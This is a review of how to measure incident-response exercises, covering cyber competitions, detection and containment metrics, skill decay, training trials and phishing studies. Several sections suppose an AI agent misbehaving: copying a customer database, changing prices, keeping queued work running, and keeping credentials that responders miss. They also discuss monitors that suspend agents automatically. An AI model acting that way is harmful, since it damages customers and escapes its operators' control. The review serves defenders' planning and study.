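In *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition*, Buchler, La Fleur and colleagues (2018) tested whether collaboration, years of experience and the number of roles a team covered could predict its scores. They studied eight student teams, 64 people in all, at a two-day regional contest in the United States in 2017. An observer sat with each team and rated its teamwork on 13 statements. The students reported their experience and which roles they could fill, such as managing servers or analysing network traffic.

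Teams that covered more roles were better at keeping services running, even after the analysis accounted for the other two factors. All three factors were associated with better scores on the business tasks organisers assigned during the contest, but the researchers could not separate their effects. When the analysis included all three, none clearly predicted how well a team resisted the red team.

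The incident response score is the result closest to this topic. No single factor predicted it, but when the analysis included all three, teams with more experience and fewer roles scored higher. The evidence is weak because the 95% interval for the effect of experience (−0.45 to 2.91) included zero, and the result for roles narrowly missed the 10% threshold the researchers applied to their other findings. The score came from written incident reports, with no partial credit for vague ones. If the finding is right, experienced teams wrote better reports. They may also have reacted faster, but no scoring category recorded when a team detected an attack.

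Studies of communication have produced mixed results. *Predicting proficiency in cyber defense team exercises* (Henshel, Deckard and colleagues, 2016) is among the work Buchler and colleagues cite as linking differences in communication to team performance. At the 2016 regional contest, Buchler's group had the students wear badges that detected face-to-face contact. Teams with less contact scored higher on services and incident response, while those with more contact did better on the business tasks. A possible explanation is that practised teams don't need to discuss routine work. Collaboration was a distinct predictor of the business-task score in 2016 but not in 2017, which is a reason to be cautious about results from a single contest.

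*Team Performance in a Series of Regional and National US Cybersecurity Defense Competitions*, a larger analysis of the national finals and four regional events, reported that experience strongly predicted service availability, performance on business tasks and defence against the red team. Access to simulation-based training was also associated with good scores on these measures, but the teams were not assigned to training at random. A university that pays for simulations may also have better teachers and attract stronger students. The scores also come from competitions rather than real incidents.

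Other researchers have tried to measure the defenders rather than their systems. *Situational Awareness as a Measure of Performance in Cyber Security Collaborative Work* proposed that defenders who understand the situation better will perform better, and collected trial data at another student contest. *The Influence of Team Workload Demands During a Cyber Defense Exercise* (2021) used a questionnaire at a Norwegian military exercise to relate workload to team effectiveness and dissatisfaction. Such measures might explain why a team was slow, but they can't replace a record of when it acted. An early study of Baltic Cyber Shield, the 2010 forerunner of Locked Shields, compared six methods, including automatic service checks, intrusion logs, observers and surveys. According to Tammsoo, it concluded that judging a team requires both technical and behavioural measures.

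### Times, and the teams that never detect

In the formulas below, A is the moment of the first harmful action, D the moment of detection and C the moment of containment.

```
time to detect  = D − A
time to contain = C − D

mean time to detect  = sum of (D − A) over teams that detected
                       ---------------------------------------
                            number of teams that detected

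mean time to contain = sum of (C − D) over teams that contained
                       ----------------------------------------
                            number of teams that contained

median = the middle value when the times are in order
         (with an even number, the mean of the two middle values)
```

The median is less sensitive than the mean to one very slow team. If five teams take 10, 12, 15, 18 and 200 minutes, the median is 15 minutes and the mean is 51, which is not close to any team's time.

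Both formulas for the mean leave out the teams that failed, which can make a real improvement look like a decline. In a hypothetical exercise, ten teams have 240 minutes to notice a misbehaving agent. Before training, six teams detect it, in a mean of 50 minutes. After training, nine teams detect a comparable incident, in a mean of 70 minutes. A manager who saw only the two means would conclude that training made the teams 20 minutes slower.

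It is possible that no team got slower. Three teams that used to miss the incident completely now catch it late, which raises the mean. If the original six still average 50 minutes and these three average 110, the overall mean is 70.

One remedy is to count every team that never detects the incident at the full 240 minutes:

```
before: (6 × 50 + 4 × 240) / 10 = 1,260 / 10 = 126 minutes
after:  (9 × 70 + 1 × 240) / 10 =   870 / 10 =  87 minutes
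```

By this measure the teams improved by 39 minutes. It is a much fairer comparison, but 87 minutes isn't really a mean time to detect, because it counts the last team at 240 minutes, when the exercise stopped. That team had still not detected the agent, and might have needed another ten minutes or another month. The figure also depends on the time limit the planners chose. If they had let the exercise run for 480 minutes and no other team had detected the agent, the same calculation would give 222 minutes before training and 111 after. The improvement would grow from 39 minutes to 111 even though no team had done anything differently.

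The median has a different weakness. Suppose the original six teams took 20, 30, 40, 55, 70 and 85 minutes both before and after training, and the three teams that made a detection only after training took 95, 110 and 125. The median across all ten teams is 77.5 minutes both times, because it depends only on the fifth and sixth fastest teams. It would therefore not reflect the most important effect of the training, which was to help the weakest teams.

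The clearest way to report detection is to give the share of teams that had detected the incident by several fixed times. In this example, before training, four of the ten teams had detected it within an hour, six within two hours, and still six by the end. After training, the figures were four, eight and nine. They show that the training helped slow teams but not fast ones, and the one-hour and two-hour figures would be the same if the exercise had lasted all day.

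Time to contain needs even more care because it starts at detection, and a team that never detects the incident has no starting point. If a team detects the agent at minute 230 of a 240-minute exercise, its time to contain can't exceed ten minutes. Late detection can therefore make a team look faster at containment than it is. Measuring from the first harmful action to containment avoids this, and planners can again assign the time limit to teams that never contain the incident.

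Detection also needs a strict definition, because an analyst who declares an incident every five minutes will eventually be right and will record a short detection time. The white team should count an alarm as a detection only if it identifies the harmful activity, and should report the number of false alarms alongside detection times.

### What can spoil the comparison

Participants usually know when an exercise starts and watch more closely than on an ordinary shift. At Locked Shields, blue teams get one day to learn their network and then face two days of attacks. Defence Cyber Marvel ran on five announced days, with optional training beforehand. Teams can also be unusually large. The four Locked Shields teams in Tammsoo's thesis reported between 118 and 285 members. These conditions probably distort time to detect the most. They may distort time to contain less, because staff in a real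 incident are also alert once they know about it. Planners can reduce the problem by announcing only a window of several weeks, or by including long stretches with no activity.

When an exercise repeats a scenario, a team that remembers where the attacker hid last time will find the attacker faster, and so will a team that has learned the exercise writers' habits. At Cyber Flag, a US military exercise, teams met the attackers each evening for some insight into the next day, according to C4ISRNET's *Cyber Flag exclusive what goes into validating a cyber team* (2017). These meetings are good teaching, but they make a better score on the last day hard to interpret. Preparation for one exercise can also fail to carry over to the next. At Locked Shields, some of team J's automatic scripts failed because the environment had changed since the previous year, and the team found this out only because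 it rehearsed the day before.

The usual advice is to test teams before and after training with equivalent scenarios rather than identical ones. *Measuring Cyber Range ROI*, from CyberDefenders, a company that sells range training, recommends this in order to measure skill rather than memory. However, it is hard to know whether two scenarios are equally difficult. If every team gets scenario A before training and scenario B afterwards, an easier B will look like successful training, so half the teams should get B first. Some teams should also take both exercises without the training in between, to show how much of the gain comes from having done an exercise before.

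Scorers also disagree. A computer can record when a credential stopped working, but somebody has to judge whether a message like "this looks odd" counts as recognising the incident. If one scorer uses the time of that message and another uses the time of the formal declaration, their times could differ by half an hour, which is more than many training effects. At Locked Shields, staff grade written work on a scale from 0 to 12, and participants' main complaint about scoring was that they couldn't tell how it worked. Planners can have two people score the same logs independently, without knowing which teams had the training, and publish how much their scores differed.

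Attackers also vary in skill. The Locked Shields organisers hold workshops to bring red-team members to a similar standard, but they accept that some can carry out more sophisticated attacks than others. A blue team may therefore look slow because it faced more skilled attackers.

With few teams, chance alone can produce large differences. Among the eight teams that Buchler and colleagues studied, the correlation between collaboration and experience was 0.52, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.29 to 0.90. The data were therefore compatible with a very strong positive link, no link, or a weak negative one. In the invented ten-team example, if the same teams took part twice, three went from missing the incident to catching it and none went the other way. If training had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction one time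 in four, so this result is too weak to justify buying a training programme.

Finally, a team can shorten its containment time by shutting down more than it needs to. The fastest way to contain an agent is to disconnect everything it might touch, and an exercise that rewards only speed will train people to do that. Yet five minutes with the whole payments system down is not clearly better than 20 minutes with one credential revoked and everything else working. In one comparison at Locked Shields, three teams had similar total scores, but one was much better at containing attacks and much worse at keeping services up, most likely because of its own defensive measures. Each containment time should therefore be reported with a count of what the team stopped unnecessarily and for how long.

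### What a tabletop exercise can time

A tabletop exercise measures what participants say they would do, so it can't time a technical action. If a participant says "we revoke the agent's credentials," the exercise doesn't show that revoking them could take 20 minutes, or fail because the only person with the necessary access has left the company.

Time in the scenario is also artificial. A facilitator may announce that six hours have passed, or give players ten minutes to discuss a decision that would take a real company all afternoon. Observers can reasonably time how long a group needs to agree on who can order a shutdown, since that discussion actually takes place, but in a real incident somebody would first have to find the people involved. A tabletop is better for judging decision quality. Observers can record whether the players asked for the right evidence and considered more than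 one cause.

Some range training has the same limitation. CyberDefenders starts its "time-to-contain" clock when the analyst has a correct account of the incident and stops it when the analyst names every affected asset and no unaffected one. The analyst only recommends the action in writing, and CyberDefenders says the action must be measured in production. The exercise is a useful test of judgement. But if an analyst improves from 60 minutes to 30, they have become faster at working out what to isolate, and their manager would be wrong to report that the company now contains incidents in half the time.

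### Measures that AI incidents add

For exercises involving AI agents, the most useful measure to add is the time from detection until the team has identified every credential the agent can use, because a team can't revoke access it doesn't know about. The team can't tell when its list is complete, so the white team needs the correct list in advance. For example, if an agent has eight working credentials, one team might list six in 12 minutes and announce that it has finished, while another takes 35 minutes to find all eight. The first team looks faster, but the agent can still get back in with the two credentials the team missed. The white team should record the share of credentials found as well as the time, and treat a team that never completes the list like one that never detects the attack.

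The clock for containing an agent should stop only when its queued and delegated work has stopped too. In the invoice example, that was 18 minutes after the dashboard showed the agent as stopped. The white team should report this gap separately because it shows how far off the responders' account of the incident was.

Time to contain can also be a poor measure for agents, because in ten minutes one agent might change three prices and another 3,000. Counting the harmful actions completed before containment accounts for this difference and may be closer to what customers care about. The results should also report containment by automatic controls separately. If a monitor suspends the agent after two seconds, the time to contain is excellent, but the company doesn't learn whether its staff could have contained the agent themselves. To find out, the white team has to run the exercise again with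 the monitor switched off.

Decision quality also has some new components, such as whether the team saved the agent's tool calls before rebuilding anything. The team's judgement of the cause is harder to score. Scorers should accept "we don't know yet" in the first hour, because penalising it would teach people to guess. They can record whether the team revised its judgement when the evidence changed, and whether it cut off the agent's access without waiting to learn the cause.

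A live model on the range makes teams' times harder to compare, because it may misbehave sooner or more obviously with one team than with another. Starting the clock at the first harmful action corrects for the delay but not for how obvious the action was. Planners who use a live model instead of a recorded agent therefore need several runs for each team.

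## Why practice should shorten response time, and when it should not

Responders spend much of an incident waiting. Somebody has to notice that an agent has done something odd, judge whether it matters, find the person responsible for the system, get permission to act, act, and confirm that the action worked. Practice can shorten each of these steps, partly because people learn from it and partly because the organisation fixes problems afterwards.

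| Wait | What people can learn | What the organisation can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | What trouble looks like in the logs | Alerts that arrive late or reach nobody |
| Judging | Which facts separate a fault from an incident | Records that analysts need and cannot see |
| Finding the owner | Whom to call and what to tell them | An outdated contact list |
| Getting authority | How to make the case for a shutdown | A rule that lets the night shift act without asking |
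| Acting | The commands and their order | Expired access and broken tools |
| Confirming | To check outside records as well as the dashboard | Shutdown steps that miss queued work |

In the invented example below, a company rehearses once, then corrects its contact list and authorises the analyst on duty to suspend an agent.

```
minutes                  before   after
noticing                    5        5
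judging                    30       30
finding the owner          45       10
getting authority          60        5
acting and confirming      20       20
total                     160       70
```

These totals run from the first harmful action to containment. Time to detect stays at 35 minutes, while time to contain falls from 125 minutes to 35. The whole gain comes from responders knowing whom to call and from a decision that managers made in advance.

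The total response time is the sum of the waits only if each starts when the last one ends, and a practised team might overlap them. If the analyst starts looking for the owner while still judging the alert, the original total falls from 160 minutes to 130, although every step takes as long as before. However, the owner will then get some calls about false alarms.

Some evidence suggests that the waits after detection are long. Cyberbit (2026), a company that sells range training, reported that teams in its exercises took a median of 62 minutes to detect an attack and another 71 minutes to begin responding. Its announcement doesn't break down the 71 minutes, so they may reflect hard technical work rather than a search for the right manager. Coordination between organisations can also cause delay. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) (2026), a think tank, described an exercise in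 which NATO teams struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones and fell short of the coordination a real crisis would require.

### Learning and repair

An organisation loses what an analyst learned when that analyst leaves, but a repair also helps people who never attended the exercise. To find out whether learning or repairs shortened response time, the organisation could give its next exercise to a shift that missed the first one. If the new shift is as fast as the trained one, the repairs probably account for most of the improvement. If only the people who took part before are faster, they probably learned something.

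The company in the example could have made both improvements without an exercise, by spending an afternoon on its contact list and shutdown policy. This is consistent with Saul's view that teams that respond well have done the governance work beforehand. An exercise can still help by showing which delay to reduce. A manager who had never seen how the 160 minutes were divided might buy faster alerts, which could save at most five minutes.

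In *Train as you fight*, a commentary on government cybersecurity, West and Gologorsky (2026) report that exercises revealed a gap in their own documented reporting process, which left out some of the people it needed, both inside and outside the team. An analyst who followed the document perfectly would still have failed to tell those people, and more training would not have fixed this unless somebody also corrected the document.

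### When the agent is faster than the team

Suppose the agent in the example copies a customer database in 20 minutes. The company loses the data whether its response takes 160 minutes or 70. Even if finding the owner, getting authority and acting took no time, noticing and judging would still take 35 minutes. The most useful result of the exercise may then be a decision to let a monitor suspend the agent automatically.

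Faster human response is worth more when harm accumulates. An agent that changes three prices a minute makes 480 changes if an unrehearsed team takes 160 minutes to stop it, but only 210 if a rehearsed team takes 70. When harm occurs at a deadline, responding faster helps only if the team would otherwise have missed it. If a payment file leaves after two hours, only the rehearsed team can stop it, and cutting that team's response from 70 minutes to 40 would make no difference. Planners should therefore estimate how quickly harm occurs before they set a target for response time.

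Craig Porter, an analyst at the research company Gartner, warned that an AI system might make thousands of decisions before a team investigates it, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. He recommended setting escalation rules in advance. The article reports no measured response times.

The US Army made a similar assumption in an April 2026 tabletop exercise, whose scenario had an adversary's AI attacking its networks faster than human defenders could respond. The head of Army Cyber Command distinguished "human speed, machine speed and organizational speed" in the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. In the invented example, finding the owner and getting authority depend on organisational speed and take up 105 of the 160 minutes. The Army held the exercise to speed up its adoption of AI agents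 for defence, and did not test whether attacks would be faster than people.

Automatic suspension costs money when a monitor stops an agent by mistake. Suppose this happens 20 times a year at $500 each time, or $10,000 a year. If the monitor prevents a $200,000 loss that would otherwise occur once in ten years, it saves an average of $20,000 a year and is worth having. If the loss would occur only once in 40 years, the monitor saves an average of $5,000 a year, which is less than it costs. An exercise can show how much work stops when an agent is suspended and how long a safe restart takes, but it can't establish how often such incidents happen.

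### How people become faster

People usually become faster at a repeated task, with large gains at first and smaller ones later. Psychologists often describe this learning curve with a power law:

```
T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

T(n) = time taken on attempt n
b    = how quickly the person improves
```

If b is 0.32, each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the time by about a fifth. An engineer who needs 20 minutes to revoke an agent's credentials the first time would need 16 minutes on the second attempt, about 13 on the fourth and about ten on the eighth. The engineer would reach that eighth attempt in eight months with monthly drills but in the eighth year with annual ones, and the ten-minute figure assumes they forget nothing in between. This is a reason to drill short procedures often instead of saving them for one large exercise.

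Judging an unclear situation requires a different skill. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. The researchers examined 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. At about 80% of them, the officer recognised the situation as typical and knew the usual response without comparing options, which the researchers called recognition-primed decision making. Officers compared options side by side at fewer than 12% of the points. By the officers' own estimates, 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

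Recognition also helped officers see when something was wrong. One led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water at what appeared to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He couldn't explain this, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. In an AI incident, an analyst might similarly notice that the agent's activity doesn't match the intrusion everyone assumes they are fighting.

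This research supports the idea that experience can shorten the judging stage, but it doesn't show that a few exercises provide enough experience. The officers had attended fires for decades, and the study included no novices for comparison. The times are also rough, because the researchers recorded answers such as "immediately" as less than a minute.

Klein later wrote *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was more sceptical of expert intuition. They agreed that people can develop reliable intuition only if their environment contains dependable clues and they have enough opportunity to learn those clues, with prompt and clear feedback. Security work often lacks that feedback, since an analyst who dismisses an alert may never learn whether it was real. An exercise can supply it, because the white team knows what happened and can tell the players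 the same day. But players may learn clues that exist only in the exercise. If every scenario starts with one loud alarm, for example, they may learn to ignore quiet ones.

### Forgetting, and practice that carries over

Skills fade when people don't use them. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998). They found almost no loss immediately after training and a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a normal distribution, an average trainee would then perform worse than about 92% of a freshly trained group. Cognitive skills faded more than physical ones, which is a concern for incident response because it is mostly cognitive work. However, 88% of the results came from laboratory studies rather than workplaces.

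*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) is a larger analysis, covering 1,344 results from 457 reports. It estimates that people who stop practising lose half of their initial gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. At that rate, the engineer who had cut a 20-minute procedure to ten minutes would need about 15 minutes after 13 months without practice. The engineer might also miss a credential well before becoming noticeably slow. The analysis covered skills that involve physical movement, so the figures are only a rough guide to work that is mostly reading logs and making decisions.

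Extra practice can slow this decline. Earlier reviews cited by Arthur and colleagues found that retention depends most on overlearning, which means continuing to practice a task after learning to do it. Studies had also found that people forget fixed sequences, such as preflight checks, faster than continuous tasks, such as tracking a target. Revoking credentials in the right order is much more like a preflight check, so a team should probably keep a written checklist and use it in drills. Spacing out sessions also seems to help in medical training. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* (2026) found better retention from repeated sessions than from a single one. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* (Oskar, Prehoda and colleagues, 2026) cautions that few studies in that field made skill decay a main outcome.

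Even a skill that people remember may not transfer to a real incident. Arthur and colleagues describe the principle that people recall information best in conditions like those in which they learned it. Training equipment needs to make trainees do what the job requires, and a realistic appearance may matter much less. A range with a different company's logo could still be good practice for tracing an agent's tokens, while a highly detailed copy would be poor practice if it displayed a list of all the tokens at the start.

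### The practitioners' case for realism

West and Gologorsky argue that government teams should follow the military principle "train as you fight". Attackers do unexpected things, and a plan or a multiple-choice test doesn't show how people will cope. They recommend including outside partners and checking practical details, such as whether the list for calling staff back to work is current. They also say teams don't need an exact replica of their network, because analysts can apply the same methods with different tools.

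Research on transfer mostly supports this last point, but whether it holds depends on which wait the exercise is meant to shorten. An analyst can learn to investigate a stolen credential on almost any network. Finding out that a forgotten script has access to the supplier database requires the company's own system or a faithful copy, while correcting a contact list doesn't require a network.

To show how to measure progress, West and Gologorsky imagine an analyst who completes a technical lab with 50% accuracy in four hours, then a comparable one 25 days later with 75% accuracy in three hours. The analyst has improved at the lab, but these scores don't measure how long it takes to find a system's owner or get approval for a shutdown. Twenty-five days is also too short to show whether the improvement would last until an incident a year later.

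Exercises can reduce those organisational delays if they include the people who would respond together in a real incident. The Idaho National Guard (2026) trains throughout the year with the state technology office and civilian partners that would respond alongside it. At NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026, 18 people from the electricity company ESB joined the Irish team, according to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026). People who have worked together can presumably reach each other faster, though neither source provides data on this.

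Companies that sell exercises make broader claims. In *Why most enterprise security teams would fail a military readiness test*, Rossey, a co-founder of the cyber-range company SimSpace, contrasts continuous military training with companies' annual tabletop exercises. IBM's *Cyber training at the new speed of attack* argues that technical staff and executives too often train separately, and proposes a joint crisis exercise based on a simulated attack on the customer's own organisation. This could expose delays in getting authority to act, which technicians can't discover by training without executives. IBM sells this service, and its article gives no evidence that customers responded faster afterwards.

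Realism is also expensive. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) lists the resources needed to create realistic timeframes and dynamics among the main difficulties of military cyber exercises. The length of a real incident is particularly hard to reproduce, because a two-hour exercise can't show what happens when the only expert has been awake for 30 hours. An organisation might be able to hold many short drills for the price of one elaborate exercise, and the drills may be better value for a procedure that people perform from memory.

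### Where the chain can break

An exercise may hardly test the longest delay. Suppose the agent in the first example acts at night and nobody notices for six hours. The total time is then 515 minutes before rehearsal and 425 after it. Rehearsal still saves 90 minutes, but that is only 17% of the total, compared with 56% in the original example. An exercise that everyone expects removes most of this delay, so it exaggerates the benefit of practice.

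Practice might still improve detection. Cyberbit reported that 13 of 18 security teams detected attacks faster in later rounds of exercises at the same level of difficulty, and that their detection rates held steady or improved. If each team were equally likely to become faster or slower, 13 or more would improve only about one time in 20, so some real improvement within the exercises is plausible. But Cyberbit mentions no untrained comparison group in its announcement, and the teams may have learned how its platform works. Cyberbit itself says that repeating a difficult scenario does not by itself demonstrate progress.

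A real incident may also look nothing like the scenario. In Klein and colleagues' study, the exception was a fire at an oil pumping station that took a week to contain. It was outside the local officers' experience, and several departments responded without a clear commander. Nine of the 22 decisions in that fire took more than five minutes, compared with none of the 134 in the other incidents. The officers could no longer rely on their experience to decide what to do, and coordination problems slowed them further.

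Exercises can lag behind current threats in the same way. The Irish Times' reporter found AI "oddly peripheral" to Cyber Coalition 2026, where the Irish team faced data theft, satellite interference and ransomware against the power system. Practising these is useful, but a team used to ransomware might unplug the infected machine and relax while an AI agent keeps running elsewhere. Contact lists and shutdown authority should carry over better to AI incidents, because they are useful whatever the cause.

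Staff turnover removes some of the benefit. If a fifth of a team leaves each year, about half of the people who took part in an exercise will have left after three years. But one departure may not matter much. Across 19 organisations and 199 analysts, Cyberbit found no individual whose presence was linked to a large difference in team performance. It recommends rotating analysts through exercises around a stable core. Rotation would spread skills, but it wouldn't help if only one person knew how to reach the model provider.

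The organisation may also never make the repairs. If the contact list stays wrong and the night shift still lacks authority, the next response could take 160 minutes however good the debrief was. Some exercises don't produce a clear list of fixes. In Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, a security researcher complains that many people hold tabletop exercises because they heard it was a good idea, and end up with "no real measurable outcome".

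Finally, practice can make people too confident. West and Gologorsky count confidence among the benefits of repeated exercises, and Arthur and colleagues cite evidence that it can reduce the stress that harms performance. But Kahneman and Klein concluded that confidence is an unreliable guide to whether a judgement is correct, especially when people face a problem outside their experience. A team that has contained five simulated agents may spend an hour on a sixth, real one before admitting that it needs the model provider's help. Planners can limit how long the team may work alone and include a scenario that it can't solve without calling the provider.

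## Controlled experiments on cyber range and attack-simulation training

Randomised trials are a good way to test whether practice helps, because assigning training by chance should make the groups otherwise similar. Researchers have run a few on cyber ranges with students. They have run far larger ones inside working organisations, but those test whether employees click on fake phishing emails rather than whether a team can contain an attack.

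### The T1GER trial

In *T1GER*, Glas, Kersten and colleagues (2026) worked with a commercial security operations centre, a company whose analysts watch other organisations' networks for signs of attack. Its junior analysts decide which alerts are harmless and which need a closer look. New recruits practise on a range that holds two days of recorded activity, including about 300,000 security events, and they search it with the software they will use at work. About 30 junior analysts had trained on it in the 18 months before the trial.

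The researchers kept the range the same and changed the teaching interface. In the original version, trainees had to ask a senior analyst in the room when they got stuck, and they learned which answers were right only at the end. The new version, called T1GER, offered hints but deducted a point for each, explained every answer immediately, and ranked trainees on an anonymous leaderboard.

The participants came from a bachelor's course in Germany and a master's course in the Netherlands. They attended a 90-minute lecture, then returned a week later and drew lots for one of two classrooms. Everyone investigated the same alert, about a flaw in the widely used logging software log4j that lets attackers run their own code on a server. They had 90 minutes to complete 16 tasks. Of the 157 students, the researchers excluded one who didn't complete the final questionnaire and 12 who failed its attention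 check. That left 77 in the T1GER group and 67 in the other.

| Measure | Original interface | T1GER | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.71 | Yes |
| Ease of following the material (1 to 5) | 3.01 | 3.49 | Yes |
| Finished within 90 minutes | 69% | 86% | No |
| Mean time of those who finished | 73.4 min | 64.9 min | Yes |
| Correct answers: analysis procedure | 57% | 55% | No |
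| Correct answers: monitoring software | 69% | 68% | No |
| Correct answers: the log4j alert | 58% | 57% | No |
| Correct answers: other alerts | 54% | 44% | No |

The difference in motivation was 0.53 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average T1GER student was more motivated than about 70% of the other group. The difference in ease, measured as cognitive load, was 0.56.

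The effect on completion is less certain. In the T1GER group, 66 of 77 students finished, compared with 46 of 67 in the other group. That difference would be significant on its own (p = 0.024), but the researchers tested eight outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely, and the p-value rose to 0.07 after they corrected for this. T1GER probably helped more students finish, since the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for education, language and experience.

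The mean times include only students who finished, and five recordings from the original group were lost to errors. Counting students who ran out of time as taking the full 90 minutes, and assuming the five lost times were average, gives means of about 79 minutes for the original interface and 69 for T1GER. Leaving out the students who failed therefore slightly understated the improvement.

However, these times were recorded during training, so they do not show how quickly the students would respond to a real alert. T1GER gave its users hints immediately, while students with the original interface sometimes had to wait for help. An analyst facing a real alert has neither the hints nor the explanations. A shorter time also did not necessarily indicate greater skill. After adjustment, the master's students took about eight minutes longer than the bachelor's students but knew more about the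 log4j alert, so they may have investigated it more thoroughly.

The last row of the table matters most for whether the training would carry over to other incidents, because those questions asked students to apply what they had learned to different alerts. The T1GER group scored ten percentage points lower on them. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in a regression that adjusted for students' backgrounds, but the researchers discounted it because the model as a whole explained very little. They may be right, since each student answered only three such questions. Still, their conclusion that the two versions produced equivalent knowledge is too strong, because they showed only that they couldn't reliably tell the groups apart.

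The sample was also smaller than planned. The researchers had calculated that they needed 198 students for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. With 144, they had that chance only for differences of about 0.47 or more, and the gap on other alerts was roughly 0.33. They later estimated that they had had about a 90% chance of detecting the effects on motivation and cognitive load. This is weak evidence that the sample was large enough, because the estimate assumes that the observed effects were the true ones, and it doesn't cover knowledge.

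The trial can't show whether range training works, because both groups used the range. Glas and colleagues acknowledge that it also had no later test of what students remembered. Of the 144 participants, 131 had no experience of a security operations centre or its monitoring software, and only two had worked in one for more than a year. The trial does suggest that a range can teach beginners about as much with less help from senior staff, which could make frequent practice cheaper.

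### Other studies of range training

An earlier trial had a similar result with a much smaller sample. Glas, Vielberth and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Cybersecurity Skill Development through Visual Programming*, used a range with a simulated industrial control system that some of them had built in 2021. Students investigated five attacks on the system and wrote rules to detect each one automatically. The researchers randomly assigned 15 students to write the rules as code and 15 to assemble them from graphical blocks. The block group reported a better experience, but both groups learned about equally well. With groups this small, only a very large difference in learning was likely to show up.

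When the range's designers first tested it, they reported that trainees knew significantly more afterwards. This is encouraging, but everyone in this test trained on the range too, so it doesn't show whether the same hours with a textbook would have taught them less. According to the T1GER paper, a 2024 study of design principles for ranges also found initial evidence, from a small exercise, of better engagement and learning.

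EduSOC is a simulated security operations centre in which AI systems play some of the incident responders. *EduSOC* (2026) reports quiz scores for 50 students before and after they used it. The mean rose from 6.50 to 7.38 out of 10, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.31 to 1.45. Most of the gain came from 19 postgraduates in information security, whose mean score rose by 1.95 points. The 20 undergraduates in IT and management gained 0.30, and the 11 in management gained 0.09.

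There was no comparison group, so some of this gain could come from having seen similar questions before. If that were the main cause, though, the undergraduates should have improved too. The postgraduates, who had the lowest scores at the start, may have had an unlucky first test and would have done better on the second anyway. A simulation may also help most when people already know enough to understand what they are looking at. In that case, results from beginners would underestimate the benefit for working analysts.

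Researchers have studied discussion exercises in a similar way. *From Paper to Platform* (2024) describes a tabletop exercise that ended an incident response course at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, where 91 computing students took part over three years. Comparing successive classes gives much weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the classes differ in more than the exercise they get.

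None of these studies followed trainees into real incidents. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of the wider field, describes evaluating training outside the job it is meant to change as a persistent weakness of the literature. It does mention a range for shipping personnel whose evaluators assessed retention and incident-response capability as well as knowledge, but even these assessments measured what people could do in a test, not how quickly their organisation contained an attack.

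### What happens when researchers test practice at work

Phishing emails trick people into giving away a password or opening a malicious file. Many organisations send their staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks sees a page explaining the mistake. These attack simulations are very small, but they are very useful to researchers because employees don't know when the next email will come and deal with it during their normal work.

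*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. The organisation had randomly assigned staff to five groups. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message. Each of the other four groups got a different type of training page, either static or interactive and either general or specific to the email.

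On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, or 17 fewer clicks for every email sent to 1,000 people. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as which email people received, training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). The benefit is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of email made a much bigger difference. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. If a company without a control group sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June, its click rate would fall by 29 percentage points, and it might well credit its training. It might make the same mistake if its second exercise were easier than its first.

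One reason for the small effect is that people got very little training. Only those who clicked saw the page, about one employee in ten in a typical month. More than half of the visits lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24% of them. Volunteers in laboratory studies willingly spend several minutes on the material, which Ho and colleagues think helps explain why those studies report much larger benefits.

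Among employees given interactive pages, those who had completed at least one session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had not. They may have learned from the training, or they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues favour learning, because people who completed a static page showed no such advantage. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since finishing the interactive version meant answering every question, which may have selected more conscientious people than scrolling to the end of a page did.

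An earlier and equally realistic experiment found that employees offered training fell for phishing more often. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months, during which each received eight fake phishing emails. Half the employees would see a voluntary training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. They also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, 2,730 times, compared with 2,155.

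The researchers suspected that training had made people feel protected. In a survey after the experiment, 43% of respondents who remembered the training page said seeing it made them feel safe. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

The same experiment also tested a change that required no learning. The company randomly assigned a third of employees to see a short warning on top of the fake emails, a third to see a detailed one, and a third to see none. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, while the others clicked 1,427 and 1,289 times. Warnings cut clicks by about two thirds, far more than any training did in these studies. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of warnings, because they appeared on every fake email, while a real filter would miss some and flag some genuine messages. Even so, this is some evidence for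 putting repairs ahead of training.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up study, tested which parts of phishing training matter. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, training reduced later failures slightly, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for failing again. The benefit may come mostly from being reminded that phishing exists. An incident exercise is also a reminder, but a company could send a reminder by email for almost nothing.

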